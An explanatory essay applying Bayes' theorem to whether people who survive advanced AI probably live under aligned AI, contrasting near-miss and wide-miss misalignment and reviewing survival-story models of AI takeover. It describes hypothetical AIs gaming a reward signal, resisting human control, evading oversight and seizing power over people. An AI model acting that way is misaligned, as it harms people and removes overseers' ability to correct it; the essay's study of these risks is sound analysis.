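# If people survive advanced AI, was the AI probably aligned? The Bayesian argument and the near-miss objection

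## What does it mean to ask whether AI is aligned, given that people survive?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people value. Researchers in the field worry most about systems far more capable than people, because people could not easily overrule such a system if its goals were wrong. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls human extinction "the default outcome" unless governments halt development.

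If misaligned AI almost always kills everyone, then people who survive advanced AI will mostly be living with aligned AI, and their survival is good news about the rest of their future. But an AI can leave people alive without sharing all of their values. It might care that humans exist but not whether they are free, or it might want them to be happy but have a warped idea of happiness. If such AIs are common enough, the typical survivor lives under one of them.

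In this question, a forecaster supposes in advance that people survive, to work out what sort of future survival would probably bring. This matters to anyone who works on preventing extinction and hopes that a good future comes with it.

### The possible outcomes

*Alignment* means that the most powerful AI systems pursue what people value, with no important part missing. Such systems might cure diseases, run most of the economy, and change course when people change their minds about how they want to live. *Misalignment* covers every other world where somebody builds very powerful AI. A world where governments ban the technology and the ban holds is neither, so the question excludes it.

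Misalignment comes in degrees. A *wide miss* is an AI whose goals have little to do with human values. The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and takes apart everything in reach, people included, to make them. A *near miss* is an AI whose goals include enough of human values to keep people or human-like minds in existence, but are wrong in some important respect. Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, imagines people asking an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. The AI tries, but its notion of a happy mind is slightly askew, and the minds it creates suffer from severe mental illness. (In workplace safety a near miss is an accident that hurt nobody. Here the sense is almost the opposite: the AI comes close to the target, and great harm may follow because it came close.)

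Those terms describe the AI's goals, and we need separate terms for what happens to people. *Survival* means only that humanity does not die out because of AI. People could survive without freedom or a good life. *Takeover* means that misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power. Extinction may or may not follow. An AI that seizes every army and data centre but leaves farmers alone has still taken over. *Disempowerment* means that people are alive but permanently without control over their future. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the world, describes a case in which a misaligned superintelligence creates a future of near-zero value but conserves *Homo sapiens*, much as people have conserved giant pandas.

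The panda world shows why we need separate terms for an AI's goals and for what happens to people. People survive in that world, but the AI could easily be a wide miss that keeps a few humans for reasons no human would recognise. Conversely, an AI that replaces living people with human-like minds of its own design is a near miss that leaves no human survivors.

Different works also define "surviving" differently, so their estimates may not be comparable. Another Forethought essay puts the chance of "Surviving" this century above 80%, but uses the word to mean avoiding a near-total loss of value. The panda world would not count as "Surviving" in this sense. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance of avoiding extinction, which must be at least as high if extinction would itself mean a near-total loss of value.

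Some worlds are hard to classify. The 2021 blog post *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* raises the worry that AI could concentrate power. At present, many people's preferences jointly steer society, and according to the post, this aggregate is more reliably benevolent than a random individual. With powerful enough AI, a "single sociopath" might steer society instead. An AI that perfectly obeys a tyrant is aligned with the tyrant but misaligned by the definition above. It is probably a near miss, since a tyrant wants people to rule.

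A harder case comes from a commenter on the post, who asks whether people will have their AIs permanently lock in their moral and factual beliefs to win status within their group. Such an AI does exactly what its users request, but whether it is aligned depends on whether "what people value" means their present opinions or the ones they would reach after reflection. On the reflective reading, these worlds are near misses, so a smaller share of the worlds where people survive count as aligned. Two people can therefore disagree about the probability of alignment only because they define "what people value" differently.

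### Counting worlds

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing supposing that another is true. We can see how this works by sorting 100 imagined worlds, all with very powerful AI, and counting them. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Kind of AI | Worlds | People die out | People survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Near miss | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Wide miss | 70 | 68 | 2 |
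| All | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The *prior* probability of alignment, before we take survival as given, is 20 in 100. We write it *a*; the priors for a near miss and a wide miss, *n* and *w*, are 10 and 70 in 100. If we discard the 70 worlds where people die out, 30 remain, and 20 of those are aligned. The probability of alignment therefore rises from one in five to a *posterior* of two in three. It rises because all the discarded worlds were misaligned, not because the AI in any world changed.

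Two numbers in the table are easy to confuse. People survive in 10 of the 80 misaligned worlds, so the probability of *survival given misalignment*, written *s*, is one in eight. Of the 30 worlds with survivors, 10 are misaligned, so the probability of misalignment given survival is one in three. Even if people rarely survive misaligned AI, misalignment can be common among the worlds where they survive, because that also depends on how many worlds were misaligned at the start.

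To see how much it depends on that, suppose alignment is rarer and near misses are more common, with 4 aligned worlds, 20 near misses and 76 wide misses. People survive in all the aligned worlds, in 16 of the near misses (the same four in five as before) and in 2 of the wide misses, so only 4 of the 22 worlds with survivors are aligned. Survival is still fairly strong evidence of alignment, since it raises the probability from 4% to about 18%. But most of the worlds with survivors are near misses, so survival can be evidence of alignment even when the AI that people survived was probably not aligned.

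### The 2021 exchange

People argued over this in the comments under *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*. The post asks whether the default outcome, if humanity does not go extinct, is closer to utopia or dystopia, and lists reasons on both sides. On the pessimistic side, most creatures have lived in a Malthusian struggle, with deaths from want keeping their numbers down, and selection tends to favour the values of conquerors. On the optimistic side, most people would prefer the world to be good for others if that takes little sacrifice, and technology keeps reducing the sacrifice needed. Most of these reasons concern tendencies in human societies, which AI could strengthen or weaken.

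One pessimistic commenter focused on the AI's goals, writing that the default non-extinction outcome is "a singleton with near miss at alignment creating large ...". A singleton is a single agent that controls the whole world.

Another commenter, surprised, asked whether misaligned AI could really be more likely than aligned AI even among the worlds without extinction. The pessimist answered that alignment is finicky and that there is a "deep pit around the peak", meaning that the outcomes just short of success are terrible.

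The sceptic still disagreed, and described two ways in which attempts at alignment typically fail. In one, the AI pursues a proxy for what people wanted. Its designers want it to satisfy requests and reward it for doing so, but it learns to trigger the reward signal. A universe arranged around that signal usually contains no people, because "person" is a complicated concept and the proxy isn't robustly tied to it. In the other, a "daemon", an unintended agent with its own goals, arises inside the system and takes over. Its goals are probably alien, so again there are no people. The sceptic allowed one exception, in which the daemon gets its values from an evolved species running a simulation, so they involve concepts that matter to humans. The sceptic thought this unlikely, and added that such a universe might equally turn out good.

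The pessimist objected that both failures end in extinction, and so leave open what is most likely when people survive. This is logically correct. The sceptic then used the extinctions in an argument from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of a fact. People survive misaligned AI with a probability far below 1 and aligned AI with probability 1, and the probability of alignment is "not that low", so misalignment is improbable given survival. The proxy and the daemon are relevant to this argument because they are the reason for thinking that most misaligned worlds end in extinction and are therefore excluded once we know that people survive.

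The pessimist did not dispute the theorem but replied with a different picture of the possibilities. In this picture, alignment is "a tiny target to hit", surrounded by near misses in which the AI has taken on enough of human values to keep people alive but shuts them out of something important. There are many things such that missing even one or two would make life bad. The pessimist therefore asked why anyone should believe, as the sceptic's conclusion requires, that an AI good enough to keep people alive has better than even odds of getting all or most of the rest right. This restates the conclusion fairly if people survive because the AI's values are partly human, but it leaves out people who survive for some other reason, like the humans in the panda world.

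The last commenter in the exchange thinks that the probability of full alignment is "extremely low" and that there is "quite a lot of space for non-omnicidal partial misalignment", meaning AI that is partly misaligned but does not kill everyone.

That seems to be the crux, and nobody in the exchange put a number on it. "Not that low" and "extremely low" could mean 20% and 4%, the two priors in the counts above, which give opposite answers. It also isn't enough for the sceptic that the probability of survival given misalignment is well below 1. In the second count it is under one in five, and the typical survivor still lives in a near-miss world. The probability has to be small compared with the prior for alignment, and a commenter who thinks alignment is extremely unlikely will find that much harder to accept.

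### Three ways for near misses to dominate

"Near misses dominate" is a natural summary of the pessimist's view, but it can mean three things that come apart.

The question can mean whether near misses outnumber aligned worlds among the worlds where people survive. The pessimist said they do, and the sceptic disagreed. They don't in the table, which has 8 near misses and 20 aligned worlds, but they do in the second count, which has 16 near misses and 4 aligned worlds.

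It can also mean that near misses make up most of the cases where people survive misaligned AI. That holds in both counts (8 of 10, then 16 of 18), and the sceptic's own reasoning supports it. If proxies and daemons leave no people behind, whoever survives a misaligned AI probably survives a near miss. Another commenter in the same discussion came close to this view by arguing that humans would be a "fitness liability" in a ruthless struggle for resources, and would escape only if the AIs operated under constraints against human extinction, which already amount to some kind of alignment, perhaps a broken kind. All of this is compatible with most survivors having aligned AI. A large number of panda worlds, or of worlds where misaligned AI tries to take over and fails, would undermine the claim about near misses.

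Finally, it can mean that near misses account for most of the expected harm, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it is. The table has 8 near misses, a minority of the worlds with survivors, and 72 other misaligned worlds. If each of those 72 is as bad as one extinction, together they account for 72 units of harm. If each near miss is 20 times as bad as an extinction, the near misses account for 160 units, but if each is only twice as bad, they account for 16. These multipliers are again purely illustrative, and the Bayesian argument has no bearing on what the right one is.

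It is also far from settled that the multiplier is large. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of processes that extract something useful from them, and *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a technologically mature superintelligence would have no such use for humanity. Disempowered people might therefore not be miserable. Extinction, meanwhile, may not end suffering. One participant in the 2021 discussion pointed out that AIs competing in a Malthusian struggle after humans are gone might be moral patients, beings whose welfare counts morally, though another guessed that this would probably not happen unless designers aimed for it. Tomasik, who takes near misses seriously, thinks it "not obvious" that they threaten more suffering in total than paperclip maximisers or aligned AI.

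## How does Bayes' theorem make survival evidence of alignment?

In symbols, the sceptic's argument in the 2021 exchange has three premises: P(S | A) = 1, *s* is well below 1, and *a* is not close to zero. Whether misalignment is improbable given survival depends on the exact values of *s* and *a*, and we need the formula to calculate it.

### From the premises to a formula

We want P(M | S), the probability that the AI is misaligned given that people survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines a conditional probability as the probability that both statements are true divided by the probability of the statement we are supposing.

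The AI is misaligned with probability 1 − *a*, and people then survive with probability *s*, so the probability that both happen is *s*(1 − *a*). People also survive in every aligned world, which adds *a* to the total probability of survival. Dividing the first quantity by the total gives

P(M | S) = *s*(1 − *a*) / [*s*(1 − *a*) + *a*]

We can check this against the first count of 100 imagined worlds, where *a* was 0.2 and *s* was one in eight. The numerator is 0.1 and the denominator is 0.3, so the formula gives one in three, the same as the count.

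Doctors use the same formula to interpret screening tests. Survival corresponds to a positive test for alignment, and *s* to the test's false positive rate, the proportion of cases without the condition that test positive anyway. *Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022), notes for a probability course at MIT, works through a disease that 0.5% of people have and a test that comes out positive for 99% of the sick and 2% of the healthy. A randomly chosen person who tests positive has only about a 20% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people that 2% of them outnumber 99% of the sick. Similarly, if misaligned worlds greatly outnumber aligned ones, the misaligned worlds where people survive can outnumber all the aligned worlds, even if they are a small fraction of misaligned worlds.

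### The odds form

The formula gets simpler if we switch from probabilities to odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 is the same as odds of 4 to 1. If we divide P(M | S) by P(A | S), the total probability of survival cancels, and we are left with

P(M | S) / P(A | S) = *s* × (1 − *a*) / *a*

The posterior odds of misalignment are the prior odds times *s*. In the first count, the prior odds were 4 to 1. Multiplying them by one eighth gives 1 to 2, which is again a probability of one in three. Equivalently, survival multiplies the odds of alignment by 1/*s*, which is 8 here. This multiplier is the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable a fact is under one hypothesis than under another.

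Survival is evidence for alignment whenever this factor is above 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general rule that a fact is evidence for a hypothesis exactly when the fact is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The sceptic's first two premises therefore imply that survival is evidence of alignment, for any value of *s* below 1. The third premise doesn't affect this conclusion, provided that alignment is possible.

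But that does not make misalignment improbable given survival, as the second count of imagined worlds showed. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished "confirmation as firmness" from "confirmation as increase in firmness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayes' Theorem* equates this with the distinction between total evidence and the increment that a new fact adds.

A second medical example from Orloff and Bloom shows that evidence can greatly raise a probability and still leave it low. Marfan syndrome, a genetic disease of connective tissue, affects about 1 person in 15,000. By their rough numbers, about 70% of people with the syndrome have at least one of a group of eye problems, compared with 7% of people without it, so an eye problem has a Bayes factor of 10. It raises the probability of the syndrome about tenfold, but the result is still under 0.07%. Another sign,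 being able to wrap a hand around the opposite wrist so that the thumb covers the nail of the little finger, has a factor of 9. Both signs together multiply the original odds by 90, which gives a probability of about 0.6%.

### How small does *s* have to be?

The table shows the probability of misalignment given survival for three priors and three values of *s*. The inputs are illustrative, not published estimates. The last column gives the value of *s* above which most survivors live under misaligned AI.

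| Prior probability of alignment (*a*) | *s* = 0.02 | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.75 | Break-even *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 9% | 43% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 4.5% | 19% | 64% | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 27.5% | 65.5% | 93% | 0.053 |

To get the break-even value, we set the posterior odds of misalignment to 1, so that *s*(1 − *a*) = *a*. Rearranging, misalignment is the likelier state among survivors when

*s* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

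The right-hand side is the prior odds of alignment. If the prior probability of alignment is at least 50%, those odds are at least 1, and since *s* can't exceed 1, survivors will never be more likely than not to have a misaligned AI. A forecaster who gives alignment even odds can therefore ignore what misaligned AI would do to people, at least if the only question is whether the probability of alignment given survival is above or below one half.

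With a prior of 5%, the break-even value is a little over 5%, because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when both are small. As a rule of thumb, a pessimist can therefore compare *s* with *a* directly. If the chance of surviving a misaligned AI is higher than the prior chance that the AI is aligned, most survivors probably have a misaligned AI.

*s* has to be small relative to the prior odds of alignment, not just much less than 1. In the bottom row, *s* = 0.1, so misaligned AI wipes people out nine times in ten. But almost two thirds of the surviving worlds are still misaligned. Misaligned worlds were 19 times as common as aligned ones to begin with, and a tenth of that leaves 1.9 misaligned worlds for every aligned one among the survivors.

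The condition on *s* is even stricter if "improbable" means more than "less likely than not". For the probability of misalignment to be below 10%, the posterior odds of misalignment must be below 1 to 9, so *s* must be less than a ninth of the prior odds of alignment. That means *s* must be below about 11% for a prior of 0.5, about 5% for a prior of 0.3, and about 0.6% for a prior of 0.05. In the last case, misaligned AI would have to kill everyone in more than 99 cases out of 100.

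The argument avoids all this when *s* is exactly zero. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, a personal essay, describes a popular but "extremely simplified" story in which everyone dies if people have not solved alignment, and the future is close to utopia if they have. In that story every survivor has aligned AI, however unlikely alignment was beforehand. But when the prior is low, this conclusion depends heavily on *s* being exactly zero. With *a* at 0.05, increasing *s* from zero to 0.02 raises the probability of misalignment given survival from zero to more than a quarter.

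Survivors would also learn things besides the fact that they were alive, and each would have its own Bayes factor. In the middle cell of the bottom row, the odds are 1.9 to 1 in favour of misalignment. Suppose the survivors find that the AI lets them overrule it, and that this is five times as likely with an aligned AI as with a misaligned one that has spared them. The odds of misalignment fall to 0.38 to 1, a probability of 27.5%. The comparison has to be with a misaligned AI that has spared people because the two observations probably aren't independent given each hypothesis, and Orloff and Bloom multiply factors from separate observations only where they are. A misaligned AI that keeps people alive is more likely than other misaligned AIs to treat them decently in other ways, so the second factor will be smaller than a comparison with paperclip maximisers would suggest.

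### Forecasts of extinction leave the answer open

People who write about AI risk often give a single number for the probability that AI causes human extinction. We can't infer from that number alone how likely it is that the AI was aligned if people survive.

When a hypothesis guarantees a fact, as alignment guarantees survival under the first premise, the posterior is the prior divided by the overall probability of the fact, a form of the theorem also given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Here, P(A | S) = *a* / P(S). Two forecasters might both put the chance of extinction at 70%, so that P(S) is 0.3, but give alignment priors of 0.2 and 0.02. The first should think that survivors have aligned AI with probability 67%, and the second with probability 7%. Both would give the same answer in a survey about extinction, but the second thinks people would survive misaligned AI far more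 often (about 29% of the time, against 12.5% for the first).

The short form also shows that survival is weaker evidence of alignment for people who expected to survive. For someone who puts extinction at 5%, with the same 0.2 prior for alignment, survival raises the probability of alignment only to about 21%, because they already expected people to survive nearly any AI. The Bayesian argument therefore raises that probability most for people who think misaligned AI is very deadly. People who think extinction is unlikely can't conclude that the AI was probably aligned unless they already thought alignment was likely.

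### If people can die out under aligned AI

So far we have assumed that people always survive aligned AI. This first premise is close to true by definition, because we have taken survival to mean only that AI does not cause human extinction. But "people survive" more naturally means that people are still around, which also requires getting through pandemics, wars and asteroids.

Let *r* be the probability that people survive given alignment. The odds form becomes

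P(M | S) / P(A | S) = (*s* / *r*) × (1 − *a*) / *a*

The two survival probabilities affect the answer only through their ratio. If *r* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.08, the answer is the same as if they were 1 and 0.1. A danger that is equally likely to kill everyone whatever the AI's goals therefore cancels out. For example, an asteroid with a 10% chance of killing everyone, whether or not the AI is aligned, multiplies both *r* and *s* by 0.9 and leaves their ratio unchanged.

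A danger matters to this argument only if alignment makes it larger or smaller. An aligned AI would presumably help people to stop pandemics. It might do less to prevent war if rival governments each had their own obedient system. A misaligned AI that had taken over the world and kept people alive, by contrast, would have no rivals to fight. With *a* at 0.3 and *s* at 0.1, the probability of misalignment given survival would rise from 19% to 32% if *r* were as low as 0.5, meaning that people died out half the time even with an aligned AI.

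*Success without dignity*, an essay about how people might avoid catastrophe partly by luck, gives some reason to set *r* below 1. It argues that once there is aligned AI of roughly human level, the world will probably change so much that "~all outcomes" should be considered possible. However, if people align human-level AI and somebody then builds a stronger, misaligned system that kills everyone, that extinction lowers *s* rather than *r*, because the most powerful AI was misaligned. Only extinctions that happen while the most powerful systems are aligned lower *r*.

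We need only the ratio, which may be easier to bound than either probability is to estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* makes the general point that where hypotheses give only vague probabilities for a fact, it may still be possible to put reasonable upper and lower limits on the ratio. Suppose we are confident only that *s* / *r* is between 0.02 and 0.1. For someone whose prior for alignment is 0.3, the probability of misalignment given survival is then between 4.5% and 19%, so the AI was probably aligned. For someone whose prior is 0.05, it is between 27.5% and 65.5%, so the limits don't settle which outcome is more likely.

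### Near misses and wide misses

A single probability of survival given misalignment covers AIs that would treat people very differently. These can be treated as separate hypotheses, because Bayes' theorem works with more than two. *Bayes’ rule, odds form* gives the example of a murder with three suspects who, if they killed someone, would use a wrench with probability 60%, 90% and 30%. On learning that the weapon was a wrench, the detective multiplies each suspect's prior weight by that suspect's probability. Only the ratios between the probabilities matter, so the detective could use 2, 3 and 1 instead.

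Our three suspects are alignment, a near miss and a wide miss, with priors *a*, *n* and *w*. Let *p* be the probability that people survive a near miss, and *q* the probability that they survive a wide miss, and let us go back to assuming that they always survive aligned AI. The weights after survival are *a*, *np* and *wq*, so

P(M | S) = (*np* + *wq*) / (*a* + *np* + *wq*)

The old *s* is still there. It is the average of *p* and *q*, weighted by how common the two kinds of miss are:

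*s* = (*np* + *wq*) / (*n* + *w*)

Now consider the extreme case in which near misses always spare people and wide misses never do. In the discussion under *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, the commenter who thought that only AIs constrained against human extinction would spare people came close to assuming this. Setting *p* to 1 and *q* to 0 gives

P(M | S) = *n* / (*a* + *n*)

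The wide misses have dropped out, so the odds of misalignment given survival are *n* to *a*. The odds are the same whether there are two paperclip maximisers for every aligned AI or two thousand, as long as the ratio of *n* to *a* doesn't change.

The Bayesian argument works by elimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends a modest version of Sherlock Holmes's remark that whatever remains after we rule out the impossible must be true. In this version, a hypothesis is very probably true, however implausible it was at first, if the evidence makes every credible alternative very unlikely by comparison. Survival makes wide misses very unlikely compared with alignment, but it doesn't do the same for near misses, which in the extreme case lead to survival as reliably as alignment does. In that case the Bayes factor between alignment and a near miss is 1, so supposing that people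 survive shouldn't change anyone's view of their relative chances.

### Two cases

Here are two illustrative forecasts, both using the extreme assumption about who gets spared.

| | First forecast | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment (*a*) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Near miss (*n*) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Wide miss (*w*) | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Survival given misalignment (*s*) | about 0.06 | about 0.08 |
| Bayes factor of survival for alignment | 16 | about 12 |
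| Misalignment given survival | 20% | 80% |

Both forecasters think that misaligned AI is likely and that people would survive it less than one time in ten. They also roughly agree on how strong the evidence is, since survival multiplies the odds of alignment by 16 in one forecast and by about 12 in the other. But one concludes that survivors probably have aligned AI, and the other that they probably don't. They disagree because the first thinks full success is four times as likely as a near miss, while the second thinks it is only a quarter as likely.

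Arguing that *s* is small would not help the two forecasters resolve this. In both cases *s* equals *n* / (1 − *a*), which is small because wide misses are so common. The sceptic's two typical failures, the proxy and the daemon, are wide misses, and both forecasters could agree that most failures are too. More evidence for this might raise *w* and lower both *a* and *n*. If *a* and *n* fell in the same proportion, the posterior would not change.

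The pessimist's challenge fits the formula better, because it is about the probability that an AI good enough to keep people alive also gets the rest of human values right. In the extreme case, that probability is *a* / (*a* + *n*), the same as the probability of alignment given survival. But it is still only a challenge. The picture of a tiny target amounts to a claim that *n* is larger than *a*, which someone who thinks training tends to get human values either right or badly wrong will reject.

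The first forecast is also sensitive to the extreme assumption that wide misses kill everyone. If people survive 5% of wide misses, the probability of misalignment given survival rises from 20% to about 30%, and if they survive more than 20% of them, it exceeds one half. These survival rates are worth considering because some people who worry about AI takeover doubt that it would usually end in extinction. Many of the additional survivors would live under AIs that care little about human values, so a forecaster could conclude that survivors probably have misaligned AI without concluding that they probably have a near miss. The second forecast is more robust, because its conclusion that most survivors have misaligned AI can fail only if near misses kill everyone more than three-quarters of the time.

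Someone who gives each of the two forecasts an even chance should average their priors, which gives 0.11 for alignment and 0.065 for a near miss. The probability of misalignment given survival is then about 37%. This is lower than 50%, the average of the forecasts' own answers of 20% and 80%, because people survive in 25% of worlds on the first forecast and only 10% on the second, so survival favours the first. Survival is therefore evidence about how hard alignment was, as well as about whether people managed it, and someone who is unsure about the difficulty should become somewhat more hopeful about both.

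This arithmetic doesn't supply its own inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists often design experiments so that everyone can agree on how probable the results are under each hypothesis, which leaves only the priors in dispute. We can't run such an experiment on human extinction. Splitting misalignment into two cases produces some of that agreement, because people who disagree about *s* may well agree that an AI that wants humans to exist will usually keep them alive. They may still disagree about whether a near miss is more likely than full success and how often an AI with little regard for human values would leave people alive, and the theorem can't resolve either question.

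## How could people survive without aligned AI?

People can survive for reasons unrelated to an AI's goals. Perhaps nobody manages to build very powerful AI, governments ban it, or somebody builds a misaligned system and people keep it in check. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort these possibilities into "survival stories" in their 2025 philosophy article *AI Survival Stories*.

The article starts from a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each survival story, one of the premises fails. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can't make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover merely living under an AI government. The article considers survival over a few thousand years, which makes every story harder to believe than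 it would be over the next few decades.

### The four stories

In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers stop anyone from building AI that could destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this partly because AI systems about as capable as human researchers could improve AI themselves, and each improvement could speed up the next. They add that disaster may not require superintelligence, since millions of human-level systems running the economy and the weapons could be dangerous enough. Some sceptics reply that larger language models won't learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human-written text to train them on. Those are reasons to expect slow progress over decades, but humanity survives this way only if researchers keep failing for millennia.

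In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. Governments would have to agree that the danger is real, give up the benefits, and trust their rivals to do the same. According to the article, an accident might bring this about by convincing people of the danger and giving governments something obvious to ban. But small accidents, though likely, rarely lead to bans, and a very large one is unlikely and might leave no one alive to impose a ban. The precedents are mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but air pollution kills roughly 7 million people a year and countries haven't systematically banned the devices that cause it.

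If accidents lead to bans on AI, preventing an accident can backfire. In one hypothetical case, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Without that disaster, nobody bans AI, and in 2040 a stronger system gets around the same technology and destroys humanity.

In the *alignment* story, very powerful AI exists but its goals give it no reason to destroy people. This is a much weaker condition than alignment as we have defined it. An AI that cares only about obscure mathematics would meet it, as would one that flies off into space. The paper even discusses an AI that rules the Earth and keeps people in a kind of wildlife refuge, though on some definitions this isn't survival. All of these AIs are misaligned by our definition.

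Even weak alignment may be hard to get. Companies will want AI workers that help them succeed at other companies' expense, so some people's AIs will have goals that conflict with other people's. An AI with almost any goal needs energy and computers, and it may resist people's attempts to control it. An indifferent AI that left the Earth would be no use to the company that made it, so the company would build one that stayed. The article expresses doubt about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people choose between a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones.

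In the *oversight* story, the AI would destroy humanity if it could, but people reliably detect and disable such systems. Human overseers make mistakes and shutdown switches sometimes fail, so even a small risk adds up over thousands of years.

Suppose, for illustration, that only oversight protects people from misaligned AI, and that it fails with a probability of 0.1% a year, independently of other years. People then have about a 90% chance of surviving a century but only about a 14% chance of surviving two thousand years, so *s*, the probability of survival given misalignment, depends on the length of the period. If the prior for alignment is 0.3 and people always survive aligned AI, the probability of misalignment given survival is 68% after one century and 24% after twenty centuries. Longer survival is therefore stronger evidence of alignment. The real risk wouldn't be constant, since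 new capabilities would sometimes get ahead of safety methods, and Cappelen and colleagues expect developers to use any extra margin of safety to build something more powerful.

### Why "very powerful AI was built" has to be a condition

The article estimates the chance of destruction by treating the four stories as coins tossed in order. Heads on any coin saves humanity, and tails leads to the next toss. The probability of destruction is therefore the probability that the first story fails, times the probability that the second fails if the first has, and so on.

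The forecasters in the table are invented examples from the article. The last two columns are calculated from their probabilities, using "aligned" in the article's weak sense.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau, ban, alignment, oversight | Humanity destroyed | Aligned AI, among all survivors | Aligned AI, among survivors with very powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.01% | 1% | 91% |
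| Moderate optimist | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.25% | 13% | 67% |
| Alignment fan | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 21.6% | 46% | 71% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 47.9% | 26% | 71% |
| Pessimist | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 65.6% | 24% | 53% |

We can check the moderate optimist's figures by counting 16 worlds. Eight have a technical plateau, four have a ban, two have aligned AI, one has successful oversight, and in one humanity is destroyed. People survive in 15 worlds, and only two of those (13%) have aligned AI. But somebody builds very powerful AI in only four worlds. People survive in three of those, and two of the three (67%) have aligned AI.

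Survivors who know only that they are alive should therefore conclude that probably nobody built very powerful AI. The Bayesian argument is about people who know that somebody did, so it must condition on very powerful AI having been built. The formula in the previous section already includes this condition, because *a*, *n* and *w* add up to 1 only if we leave out the worlds with a ban or a plateau.

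It is easy to choose the wrong prior when borrowing a number from a forecast. Across all 16 worlds, the probability of aligned AI is 2 in 16. Using that as *a* in the formula, with *s* at one half (oversight saves people from misaligned AI half the time), gives a 78% probability of misalignment given survival. The correct prior is 2 in 4, which gives 33%.

The strong optimist is an extreme case of the same thing. This forecaster thinks alignment would almost certainly work, but that 99% of the time a plateau saves humanity before alignment matters, so alignment is rarely the reason people survive.

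Every figure in the last column is above one half. Oversight only gets a chance where alignment has failed, so if the two are equally likely to work when their turn comes, alignment saves more worlds. A forecaster would have to think oversight considerably more reliable than alignment to reverse this. (The exact condition is the break-even rule from the previous section, since oversight's success rate is *s* in this model.)

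But the weak sense of alignment inflates these figures. If one of the moderate optimist's two "aligned" worlds has an indifferent AI, only one of the three surviving worlds with very powerful AI is aligned by our definition. If people in the "destroyed" world are alive but have lost their autonomy, that world also counts as survival in our sense, and the share falls to one in four.

Cappelen and colleagues use their model mainly to argue that the chance of destruction is significant, at least 5%. Someone who thinks a plateau is at most 80% likely can get below 5% only by giving alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of saving humanity. The model is very sensitive to its inputs. The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist in each story, and the pessimist's resulting chance of destruction is 6,561 times as high as the optimist's. The preprint also seems to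 contain a calculation error. For a forecaster who gives each story between a 5% and 25% chance, it reports a chance of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32%.

There is little evidence for choosing between these forecasters. Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that experts often give their best guesses because there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe. I trust the comparison between the last two columns more than any number in them.

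### Replies to the survival stories

The journal *Philosophy of AI* published several replies. The one that matters most for the Bayesian argument is *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, in which Dung (2025) says that the four stories leave out "multipolar" worlds with many superhuman AIs. These AIs might all be misaligned and beyond human control, yet stop one another from taking over. Similarly, perhaps no human has ended humanity because nobody can do it alone and large groups find it hard to coordinate.

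If the list of survival stories is incomplete, multiplying together the probabilities that each one fails gives too high a probability of destruction. Dung therefore treats the result as an upper bound. Arguments that describe particular routes to destruction give a lower bound, because they leave out other routes. He suggests using both. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

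In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept multipolar worlds as a fifth survival story and agree that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They argue by analogy that if we have listed the obvious reasons a friend might miss a party, it would be odd for the friend to miss it for a reason we never thought of.

In a fifth story, rivalry between misaligned AIs saves people. This possibility lowers the chance of destruction but makes survival weaker evidence of alignment. If rivalry saves people half the time when everything else has failed, the moderate optimist's chance of destruction halves, to about 3%. But among survivors with very powerful AI, the share with aligned AI falls from 67% to 57%, because all the extra survivors have misaligned AI.

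The paper also considers worlds where some AIs are aligned and others are not. If, for example, 30% are aligned and the AIs bargain, people might end up with about 30% of the resources. That could be better than a 30% chance of a single aligned AI taking everything. But the AIs might fight instead, or the misaligned ones might be able to kill people anyway. The aligned AIs might also be weaker, if aligning an AI reduces its capability.

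In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that the article fails to show that powerful AIs would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Nation-states have conflicting goals and favour some people over others, but this alone is little reason to expect them to destroy humanity. The fact that power is useful for almost any goal isn't enough either. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. According to Svarc, the article needs the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, an AI would do best by pursuing power even if this destroyed humanity.

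Cappelen and colleagues answer that states keep the peace partly by deterring one another, which requires roughly comparable strength, and that people may have no way to deter a superintelligence. They also say that they meant only to lower the probability of alignment, not to prove that it will fail.

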